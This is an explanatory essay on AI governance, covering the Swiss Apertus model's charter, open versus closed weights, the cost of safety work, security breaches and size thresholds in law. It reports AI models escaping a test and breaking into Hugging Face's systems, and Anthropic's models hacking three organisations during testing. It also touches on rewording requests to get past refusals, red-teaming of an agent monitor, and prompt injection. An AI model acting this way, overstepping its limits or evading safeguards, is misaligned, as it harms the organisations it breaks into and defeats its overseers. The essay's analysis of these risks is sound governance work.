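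Hernández-Cano and colleagues then surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Each respondent read the articles one at a time, in random order, and rated how far chatbots should follow each one, from "always" to "always not". On average, 97.3 per cent of those who took a side agreed that chatbots should follow an article. Support was lowest, at 92.6 per cent, for the article that stops the model from giving licensed medical, legal or financial advice. Average agreement falls to about 91 per cent if neutral answers are included.

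The result is good evidence that the charter doesn't offend many people in Switzerland, but weaker evidence that they chose it, because few people will vote against courtesy or sound reasoning and respondents could not remove, add or rewrite articles. A second task was more revealing because respondents had to choose between the articles by ranking them. They put knowledge and reasoning first, and gave relatively low importance to collective decision-making, the article closest to Switzerland's political tradition.

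Someone also has to interpret a charter. For version 1.0, the team sorted training questions into ordinary and controversial ones. An existing scoring model, trained on other people's preferences, graded answers to the ordinary questions. For the controversial ones, the team gave the whole charter to Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had it rate each answer from 1 to 9 without an explanation. The team then trained Apertus to favour highly rated answers. Schlag (2026), the project's technical lead, describes this as training "without direct human feedback". The Swiss public endorsed the charter in a small survey, but the team relied on a Chinese company's model to apply it to controversial questions. The team published the prompt, so anyone can repeat the process with a different model and see whether the ratings change.

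Version 1.5 added a short final stage of charter training. The model answers a question, a newer Qwen model reads the answer alongside the charter and writes suggestions, and training moves the model towards the answer it would have given if it had seen those suggestions. Xu and colleagues also tried letting Apertus criticise its own answers. This made it follow the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2 per cent against 67.4 per cent, but reduced its mathematics performance by roughly 3 per cent, so they kept Qwen as the judge.

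The team left the final training stage out of the 70-billion-parameter version because it seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. After the release, they traced the problem to an inconsistent setting in their own software. The omission probably mattered little, since earlier training had already moved the larger model a long way towards the charter. But the team twice chose skill at mathematics over obedience to the charter. Both choices are defensible, but outsiders had no vote on either and know about them only because the team wrote them down.

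In 2025 the team planned to open the charter to revision through a "democratized process" involving other institutions and communities. By July 2026 it had been renamed the Apertus Charter, according to *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) by Public AI, which offers Apertus to users abroad. Xu and colleagues still refer readers to the charter introduced with version 1.0. They describe community work that includes hackathons, workshops and round tables with companies, but no public revision of the charter.

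### Safety tests and the power to block a release

Before releasing version 1.0, the team tested a copy with its refusals disabled, since anyone who downloads a model can disable them. When asked how to make chemical or other mass-casualty weapons from household materials, the copy produced fragments that included worrying ingredients, but nothing more useful than what people can quickly find elsewhere. The team judged that none of its findings justified delaying the release.

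For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues made this manual review a condition of release, so a single likely and serious danger could block the release. They also gave independent testers access, including to copies of the model that didn't refuse requests, while there was still time to act on the findings. But they don't describe any outsider who could veto the release. They kept the detailed test criteria private because the criteria could help an attacker, and they offer the review itself only on request. Even a developer that publishes its training data has controls that the public must take partly on trust.

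Apertus's published safety scores are middling. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the smaller version 1.5 model complied with 1.3 per cent of plain requests but 31.5 per cent of requests reworded to get round its refusals. Across the whole test it complied 26.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for a similar-sized Qwen model and 39.2 per cent for Meta's much larger Llama 3.3. Xu and colleagues say the main protection against malicious use of Apertus is its limited ability. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, told Swissinfo that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Much of the safety of Apertus so far therefore comes from its weakness, which makes it little evidence of how the same arrangements would cope with a model as capable as the leading ones.

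Members of the public can change their own copies of Apertus. Xu and colleagues point out that anyone running the model who disagrees with a principle "can see what to change, and retrain". Swissinfo reports four million downloads, at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred modified versions, including one that a Singaporean project adapted to South-East Asian languages. Retraining takes skill and hardware, so most citizens can't do it in practice.

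People can also ask the team to remove their personal data. According to the model's download page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team responds by updating its data filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year, and it advises users to replace their copies every six months. It supplies no filter to block the information in the meantime. Downloaders must also accept an acceptable use policy. This gives the team a record of who agreed to it, but the Apache licence lets downloaders pass copies to people who never saw the policy.

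### Concentrated power as the danger

Many supporters of open models would accept these gaps because the outcome they fear most is a few organisations controlling the most powerful technology, however careful those organisations are.

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues against proposals to license the developers of the most capable models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, just as a computer maker can't rule out blackmail by email. A regulator who insists on such a guarantee will push developers to keep the full model to themselves and offer the public a restricted service. People inside the company will then have a much stronger tool than everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them. They can use it to build the next model faster,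 which increases their lead.

Howard expects people without the full model to try to get it. Some will steal it or bribe someone for it, some will pay to train their own, and others will rise to the top of the organisations that have one, so that a laboratory founded with good intentions ends up run by people who are expert at chasing profits. Howard thinks a licensing board would make things worse, because companies could capture it and it would decide who may build the technology at all. Howard would instead regulate uses, by making people liable for the harm they do with a model and requiring them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

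The argument depends on the claim that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But developers run their models throughout development, if only to test them, so building and using a model are less separate than Howard suggests. Howard's central premise is that access to the full model confers enormous power, but if so, publishing the model gives that power to criminals as well. Howard replies that most people are not criminals and that the rest of society, equally well equipped, will outmatch those who are. Amodei doubts that this holds for biology.

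Konwinski gives an example from 2026. Anthropic had a policy that could quietly worsen its product's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model on them. Researchers objected that the company was altering the model's behaviour without telling users, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski, who writes that "good intentions are not a governance system", objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to decide.

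The episode can support either side. A rich company with a closed model gave way to outsiders who had no formal power over it. But they could object only because they had found out, and nothing obliged Anthropic to listen.

Konwinski proposes a research commons that would draw on public and philanthropic money and on staff from universities and industry. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies.

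The technologist Ramez Naam, who was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, considers concentration of power the greatest risk. In an interview reproduced in *Plural AI* (Naam, 2026), he compares AI to the printing press, which Pope Alexander VI tried to bring under church control in 1501. Naam wants many developers, and wants them to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". He would reconsider if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of human extinction. Many of his opponents already believe this, which explains much of their disagreement with him.

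None of this is mainly an argument for small developers. Naam says that several competing companies with closed models are already much less risky than a single company, and that open weights add further protection. Publishing weights also spreads power unevenly, because people who download a model still can't train the next one. Konwinski estimates that a new leading model costs billions of dollars in total. A town whose services depend on a free model is still affected by its developer's decisions about future models.

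### Every user's control and the public's

Critics of release reply that it gives control to each user and takes it from the public as a whole. In the Apertus survey, 98.9 per cent of respondents who took a side wanted chatbots to follow the charter's article on preventing harm. A public authority could in principle hold Apertus's developer to that wish if the model were closed, but because it is open, anyone in the remaining 1.1 per cent can train the article out of a private copy, and no majority can prevent it. Xu and colleagues offer people who disagree with the charter the freedom to retrain the model, and that freedom includes removing this article.

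In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Elizabeth Seger, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguished four things people may mean by "democratising" AI: letting more people use it, letting more people help build it, sharing the profits, or sharing the decisions. Publishing a model's weights helps with the first two but does not by itself give anyone a say in decisions. It can also conflict with shared decision-making. A fair and well-informed public process might conclude that a particular model is too dangerous to publish, but a developer that had already published it in the name of democracy would have taken that decision away from the public.

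Seger also thought that public access to a technology can help people make better decisions about it. The release of ChatGPT, for example, taught millions of people roughly what such systems could do. ChatGPT was a closed product, so this benefit doesn't depend on open weights.

Supporters of release can fairly answer that the public seldom controls closed models either. A company that runs its own service can switch a model off, but voters can make it do so only if a law or a contract gives them that power. After a release, governments can still enforce the law against people who commit crimes with a model, businesses that build it into products and websites that host it. But publication removes the single place where a public decision could take effect for every user at once. That loss is serious if the model is dangerous and a government is willing and able to act, and slight otherwise.

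Public control and open weights are therefore compatible as long as the public, or a body answerable to it, decides before the release. Apertus has the institutions for this, since its public funders could require a published safety case and a formal decision by someone outside the team before each new version appears.

### Whether commitments last

Young developers often promise openness or caution, but later conditions make those promises hard to keep. OpenAI, for example, became less open over several years. It at first held back GPT-2, saying people might use it to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Chatham House notes that with GPT-3 and GPT-4 the company became less open still and stopped providing even basic documentation. In February 2023 OpenAI declared that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness" and said it now aimed to share access safely.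 It has since become somewhat more open, releasing the open-weight model GPT-OSS in 2025.

Mistral has switched between open and closed releases faster. It started in mid-2023 as an open-source laboratory, but in early 2024 it declined to publish the weights of its new model, Mistral Large. In late October 2026, it published the weights of Large 4, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Critics cited by Chatham House doubt that safety alone explains why companies retreat from openness, since closing a model also protects a company's market value. Outsiders have difficulty telling the two motives apart because either could lead a company to withhold its weights.

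Large developers have been no more consistent about caution. Several had promised in their safety frameworks to stop development or withhold a model if it neared a dangerous level of ability before adequate safeguards were ready. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and want Anthropic to reverse the change it made in the third version of its framework.

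Some of the companies justified the change by pointing to their competitors. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one takes the lead and the world is no safer. This may well be true for a single company, but if every company makes its restraint depend on the others, the least careful one sets the standard for all, and each can blame the rest. Only a law or an agreement that binds them all would remove that excuse.

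The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group and its panel includes prominent critics of the industry, so its choice of words deserves some skepticism. The companies' retreat from their pledges is easier to verify, because they publish their frameworks and anyone can compare the old and new versions. Outsiders could see the pledges weaken but had no way to enforce them.

Neither being small nor being open seems to ensure that a developer keeps its commitments. OpenAI was small when it promised openness, and its need for money helped end that openness. Mistral has far less money than the American companies and has changed its policy on open weights twice. As of June 2026 the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full safety framework, so its return to open weights was not based on any published rule for when to withhold a model. Apertus's developers have kept their promises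 about weights, data and code through two releases, but that record covers only one year, and they have not yet fulfilled their promise to let the public help revise the charter.

Promises about openness have one advantage over promises to pause, which is that people can keep what a developer has already released. When Mistral withheld its new model in 2024, people who had downloaded its earlier ones kept them and the permission to use them. If a company withdraws a pledge to pause before it takes effect, outsiders are left with nothing. To make such a pledge last, a developer has to give someone else the power to enforce it. A publicly funded developer could do this fairly simply, by agreeing that its supercomputing centre will cut off its computing time if an independent reviewer finds that a model has crossed a stated limit. Private companies could write a similar condition into their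 contracts with the firms that rent them computers, although those firms earn more when training continues.

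## What safety work costs and who can pay

A promise to test a model or guard its weights is worth little unless someone pays for the work. Before a release, a careful developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, has people attack it to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and trains it to refuse harmful requests. After the release, the developer watches for misuse and investigates incidents. It also has to keep thieves out of its computers. Critics of small developers say that only rich companies can afford all this. Published figures support this claim for some parts of the work but not for others.

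### What each part costs

Testing has the clearest prices. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects what researchers have paid to run well-known tests. Most of these measure general ability, but their prices are a fair guide to the price of testing for danger, because many tests for danger also have the model act as an agent and carry out a long task on a computer. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce twenty machine-learning papers from scratch. Each run costs about $9,500, including $1,320 for another AI model to mark the results.

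One run isn't enough to measure an agent reliably, because results vary between runs. On a customer service test, an agent's success rate fell from 60 per cent to 25 per cent when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Eight runs of PaperBench cost more than $75,000. For the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents under the same conditions, running nine models through nine tests once cost about $40,000, so eight runs of everything would cost roughly $320,000.

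Sums like these are a serious obstacle for a university group that wants to compare many companies' models, but a developer only has to test its own. A ninth of $320,000 is about $36,000, or a thousandth of the lower estimate of Apertus's computing cost. The bill rises if the developer tests throughout training. EleutherAI saved 2,464 copies of its Pythia models during training, and Hugging Face cites a warning that testing so many checkpoints can cost more than the training. Researchers can often make a test of simple questions a hundred times shorter and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they have shortened agent tests only by a factor of two to three and a half.

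Computing is sometimes the cheap part of safety work. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, built RE-Bench to test whether agents can do AI research, an ability that several companies' safety frameworks treat as potentially dangerous. A single pass costs between $140 and $840 in computing, but METR also needed 71 attempts by human experts for comparison, each lasting up to eight hours.

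The available figure for red-teaming comes from METR, which reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Most developers could afford three weeks of one person's work, if they can find someone with the skill.

Developers seldom publish the cost of safeguard training separately. Some of the work takes few people. One person was the main author of Anthropic's "Constitution", the 84 pages of moral guidelines for Claude, according to Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026, reprinted in Mint). Training a model to follow such a document takes computing time and repeated testing, and it can weaken the model's other skills, as the Apertus team found with mathematics.

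Incident response is harder to budget for. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. The Deep View reported that Anthropic went through more than 141,000 test transcripts and found that its models had hacked into three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. A small developer runs fewer tests, so it has fewer transcripts to search, but it may have nobody free to search them.

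### Fixed costs and costs that grow with users

Tests for dangerous abilities, red-teaming before release and safeguard training cost about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. The costs of monitoring and most incident response grow with use. Security has a minimum cost for any developer with something worth stealing, and that cost rises with every employee, office and supplier.

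Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. A safety programme that costs $10 million uses half of a $20 million budget and 0.1 per cent of a $10 billion one. The table adds the cost of monitoring, at an invented price of $1 per user per year.

| Invented developer | Annual budget | Users | Fixed safety work | Monitoring | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, closed | $20 million | 1 million | $10 million | $1 million | 55% |
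| Small, open-weight | $20 million | 1 million | $10 million | None | 50% |
| Large, closed | $10 billion | 1 billion | $10 million | $1 billion | 10.1% |

Nearly all of the large developer's safety spending goes to monitoring. The open-weight developer doesn't pay for monitoring because it leaves the job to whoever runs copies of its model. A hosting company may do it well, but probably nobody monitors a copy on a private computer.

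The table understates the large developer's costs, because more capable models need more tests and a company that releases several models a year has to repeat them. But the fixed work would have to cost $1 billion, a hundred times the table's figure, to take up a tenth of the large developer's budget.

A small developer can lower its fixed costs by building less capable models, which need fewer tests for dangerous abilities. It can't save this way if its model is as capable as the leading ones, because a test for help with biological weapons costs a small developer as much as a large one. The critics' argument about cost is therefore strongest against a developer with little money and a very capable model.

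### Whether rich companies spend the money

A developer that can afford safety work may not pay for it. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

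*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a theoretical model of how a developer should divide its chips, assumes that 5 per cent go to safety research. Nobody measured that figure, but if it were right for Anthropic, the safety share would cost about $450 million over six months, more than four times the highest estimate for all the computing used for Apertus. A large developer can therefore spend more on safety than a small developer's entire budget, even if safety gets only a small share of its resources.

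When the large companies refused to say how many people worked on safety, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate the number. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. In March 2026 it put the total at 373 of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 per cent.

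The firm's count could be too high because it included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in schemes that pay for reports of security flaws, and research fellows on temporary contracts. But many people don't describe their jobs online, which could make it too low. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said it was too low but declined to give their own figures. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 safety staff there "materially understates" the number whose daily job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its main teams. xAI did not reply.

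Anthropic's objection is reasonable, since an engineer who builds a filter may not have "safety" in their job title, but it would be more persuasive if it included a number. The count depends heavily on the definition. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which counts full-time technical safety researchers, lists 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. The estimates differ in both date and definition, so they can't show whether the teams grew, and neither measures what the staff achieved.

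OpenAI's record shows why outsiders want figures they can check. In 2023 it promised 20 per cent of its computing power to a new "Superalignment" team for safety research, but dissolved the team within a year. Recent job advertisements suggest that growth has since shifted towards sales. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that sales and related work rose in a year from 17 to 31 per cent of open positions at Anthropic, and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. These figures cover only the jobs being advertised, and the mix of existing staff may be quite different.

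Delaying a model for safety can also cost money. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. A company with revenue of $16.3 billion in half a year can survive such a delay more easily than a startup whose investors are waiting for its next model.

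### Security failures at large developers

One would expect money to help most with security, because it takes specialist staff, guarded buildings and constant monitoring. Large developers also have more to lose. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that someone who steals the weights of a closed model gets its abilities without paying to train it, and can run it without the developer's safeguards. A stolen model is about as hard to recall as an open-weight one, although it may stay with a single thief.

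On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three on a five-level scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level can withstand conventional attacks but is vulnerable to a state with advanced hackers. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the ratings came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify them.

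Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither is fully at level three. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had conceded in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required.

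Rosen proposes isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting what employees can see. These measures would slow the development of new models, and a company racing its competitors may find the delay harder to accept than the expense. In response to the report, Anthropic said that stopping state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection.

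Two incidents that autumn did not require a state's resources. In early October a security startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's business systems. Its researchers had tried for several days to get in and failed. They then used AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to get in through flaws in business software that Anthropic gets from other companies. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and internal messages.

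Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said that Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said that its own monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules of Anthropic's testing scheme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

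Both companies have an interest in how the story sounds. Cathedral, for example, sells cybersecurity services to the American government. Alex Stamos, the head of information security at the AI startup Cognition, is more detached. According to Inc. Russia, he reviewed the findings, called them serious, and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

On 30 September, OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI used its own models to work out where the device had come from. The company then installed a camera in the room, which had not had one, and the FBI says it recorded one of its engineers checking behind the television. OpenAI fired the engineer, whom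 prosecutors have charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The company said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

Smaller companies have had break-ins too. Fireworks, a company founded in 2022 that supplies AI systems to more than 10,000 customers, had two in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the hackers took billing records, datasets and digital keys. In the second attack they got in through a supplier, as Cathedral had at Anthropic. These cases are too few to show whether rich or poor companies suffer more break-ins for their size, and a company without good monitoring may never learn of a break-in. The cases do show that the large developers had left some fairly ordinary gaps open despite their spending.

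### How a small developer can manage with less

A small developer that publishes its weights saves a lot on protecting them from theft, because anyone can download them. But the saving begins only at release. Until then, somebody could take the weights or tamper with the training data, and a developer that might decide against publishing has to guard the weights.

Publishing weights also doesn't protect the data that users send to the model through a hosting company, such as a hospital's notes on its patients. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes how attackers stole users' prompts from three companies that run AI models for customers. OpenRouter responded by removing 125 connections from its list of those that keep no user data.

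Developers can also save money by sharing tools. A filter that recognises requests for weapons is expensive to build but can be copied for almost nothing, so it makes little sense for every small developer to build its own. François and colleagues made sharing a theme of the 2024 Columbia Convening in San Francisco and mapped the existing tools. They found that many duplicated one another or didn't work together, which raises costs for anyone using an open model.

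The participants also found few safety tests for languages other than English or for models that handle images and sound, and few defences for agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Shared tools also go out of date as new uses appear, and a free tool has no paid team to update it unless a sponsor provides one.

The Open Secure AI Alliance is trying to fill such gaps with far more resources. Nvidia launched it on 27 July 2026 with more than 35 partners, and it had over 120 members by 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Early contributions listed in The Indian Express' *What is Open Secure AI Alliance?* include a model file format from Hugging Face that can't secretly run malicious code, tools from the computer maker HPE that check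 an AI system's identity before it reaches sensitive resources, and a set of agents built by Microsoft that look for exploitable bugs.

Developers can also share incident response. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* proposes an exchange called SAFE that would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, warn those affected and develop common safeguards against repeated failures. A small developer could then learn from other developers' accidents. The exchange is still a proposal open for comment, and it would be more useful if the companies with the most capable models took part. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the alliance's founding members.

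Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* quotes several sceptics. Gene Moody, of the software company Action1, objects that users can strip out safety controls, so a better filter helps only people who choose to keep it. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, wants agreed rules on who is liable when an agent does more than its users allowed. Free tools can't settle liability, and developers still have to decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. The alliance also leaves small developers reliant on large companies, whose priorities may change.

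Outside testing is a third way to save money. Government institutes can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, as they did with Kimi K3, and a public institute doesn't have to charge the developer. But testing that starts after the public release comes too late to stop it. To get results before release, a small developer has to give the testers early access and be prepared to wait, as the Apertus team did with version 1.5.

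Testers' time is scarce too. METR, a small non-profit, relies on donors and credits their support for its recent hiring (*June 2026 progress report*, 2026). In June 2026 it published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, done before the model's release, and in November it assessed how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. It makes sense for METR to examine the most capable models first, but small developers may then have to wait.

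Outsourcing tests creates its own security risks. In early May 2026, hackers who may have been seeking access to leading companies' models began a sustained attack on METR. They used AI agents to search its public systems for flaws and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. METR (2026) admits that during the same period it had accidentally left open a way to query one of its databases. Anthropic's models also broke into the three organisations during an outsourced test, run with the security firm Irregular. A developer that relies on outside testers still needs someone on staff who understands the tests well enough to supervise them.

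### How the law treats size

Legislators have to decide which developers must do this work and which they will excuse. California, New York and the European Union (EU) all draw their lines partly by the amount of calculation used in training, counted in operations such as single additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each weight and each token of training text:

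training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The larger model in the first version of Apertus had 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a little under two-thirds of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a sixteenth of California's threshold of 10²⁶.

| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties | Small or open developers |
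|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Frontier developers", which train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; "large" ones also had revenue above $500 million the year before | All: publish basic facts about each new model and report critical incidents. Large ones: also publish and follow a safety framework and disclose risk assessments | Lighter duties below $500 million in revenue; no exemption for open weights |
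| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, defined by the same two figures | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Exempts academic research at universities |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter rules above 10²⁵ operations | All: technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data. Above the threshold: also test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model | Excuses open-source models from most technical documents, but only below the stricter tier |

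California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers must also review their safety frameworks every year and send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can enforce these published frameworks by fining a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own.

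SB 53 already reflects the argument about public weights. It requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they secure "unreleased model weights", which excludes any they have already published. The law also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could give universities and startups some of the computing power they can't afford.

In the EU, a model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence lets people use, change and pass on the model, and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's design and use. Even then, the developer must still provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, and such a model loses the exemption. The developer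 can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can put a smaller model in the stricter tier if it is capable or widely used enough. Openness therefore excuses developers from some paperwork, but not from safety tests on the most powerful models.

### Revenue or computing power

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI startups, wants the law to use revenue thresholds instead. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argues on the firm's behalf that a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors, whereas a startup may spend most of its investors' money on one training run. The firm gains if its startups escape regulation. One of its founders, Marc Andreessen, also sits on Cathedral's board.

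Appenzeller and Perault make a good criticism of thresholds based on cost. Developers often build on one another's models, so it is hard to say what any of them cost. Their example is a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on worked answers from R1, another DeepSeek model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind it at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. A law with a threshold of $100 million could therefore cover DeepSeek's model or miss it, depending on which costs the regulator counted.

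Appenzeller and Perault object to thresholds based on computing power mainly because they become outdated. As chips improve, small companies become able to do training runs that once needed a huge data centre, and a rule meant for the largest developers begins to apply to startups. Lawmakers can raise the threshold, but Appenzeller and Perault doubt that they will do it fast enough.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, argues that computing thresholds protect startups, because tests for dangerous abilities are expensive and every new model might need them if there were no threshold. Under its proposal, computing power would serve only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would be tested, and the government would restrict only those that proved dangerous. If a generation of models turned out to be harmless, the government could raise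 the threshold.

Computing power is also known before a model is released, while revenue comes afterwards, too late to prevent the release of a dangerous model. The essay concedes that small models sometimes outperform larger ones and that newer methods get more ability out of a model after its main training. SB 53 addresses part of this by counting the computing a developer uses for later fine-tuning, but it can't account for a design that reaches the same ability with a tenth of the operations.

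The level of a revenue threshold matters as much as the principle of having one. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal of $100 billion a year as one that would still separate startups from large companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $46 billion, so that threshold would have exempted a leading developer. They also reasonably complain that a Colorado proposal of $5 million would cover many startups.

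Revenue is a fair measure of who can pay for safety work, although it would understate the means of a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell. Computing power is a rough measure of whose models need the work. SB 53 uses both, so a developer that trains a very capable model but has little revenue doesn't have to publish a safety framework, even though low revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous. A law could close this gap by requiring the same tests of every model above a certain capability and having the state pay when the developer can't. At the prices Hugging Face collected, the computing for a standard set of tests would cost the state very little. Most of the expense would be specialists to design the tests and interpret the results.

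## How far harm can spread

Revenue and computing power measure a developer's size, but the damage its model does also depends on the model's reach, which can be wide even when the developer has little money.

### Two kinds of reach

A large developer with a closed model serves all its users from one place, so a mistake in an update can affect every user within hours, and so can the correction. The company can also withdraw the model. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model that passes risky security questions to a safer model. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic could comply because it controlled the service, though the order applied to harmless customers as much as to dangerous ones.

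A published model spreads by copying. The developer may know how often people downloaded the model from its own page, but that number is a poor guide to how many people use it. One company may download the model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated system may download it every night and never run it. People also pass on copies and altered versions, which the developer cannot count, correct or recall. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone can run such copies on private systems where nobody can monitor them.

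Hardware limits this kind of reach for the biggest models. Estimates of the hardware Kimi K3 needs range from eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips to 64 or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people who download it can't run it, so they have to use a hosting company, which can filter requests and close accounts much as Anthropic can. But this limit weakens with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less.

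Hosting companies already account for a lot of open models' use. Mozilla found that in August 2026 eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter were open-weight, seven of them built in China. If the hosts cooperate, problems with an open model may therefore be correctable across much of its use. Nobody can correct the private copies, which are also the obvious choice for someone who wants to hide what they are doing.

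### A formula for misuse

A rough way to compare the two kinds of reach is to multiply four quantities:

expected harm = users × rate of attempted misuse × share not blocked × severity

The table works this out for one year with invented numbers, and counts every success as equally severe.

| Invented case | Users | Attempted misuse | Attempts | Blocked | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 1 billion | 1 per 100,000 users | 10,000 | 99% | 100 |
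| Open model that attracts misuse | 5 million | 1 per 10,000 users | 500 | 10% | 450 |
| Open model with the closed model's misuse rate | 5 million | 1 per 100,000 users | 50 | 10% | 45 |

In the second row, the open model has a two-hundredth of the closed model's users but four and a half times as many successes. In the third row, it has fewer than half as many successes as the closed model. The two rows differ only in how often users try to misuse the model, and nobody knows that rate for private copies. It might be high, because people whom a closed service refuses or bans will look for something else. It might also be low, because running a model takes some skill and many of those who do it are researchers, hobbyists or businesses. Confident claims that small open developers cause more misuse than large closed ones, or less, usually depend on a guess about this rate.

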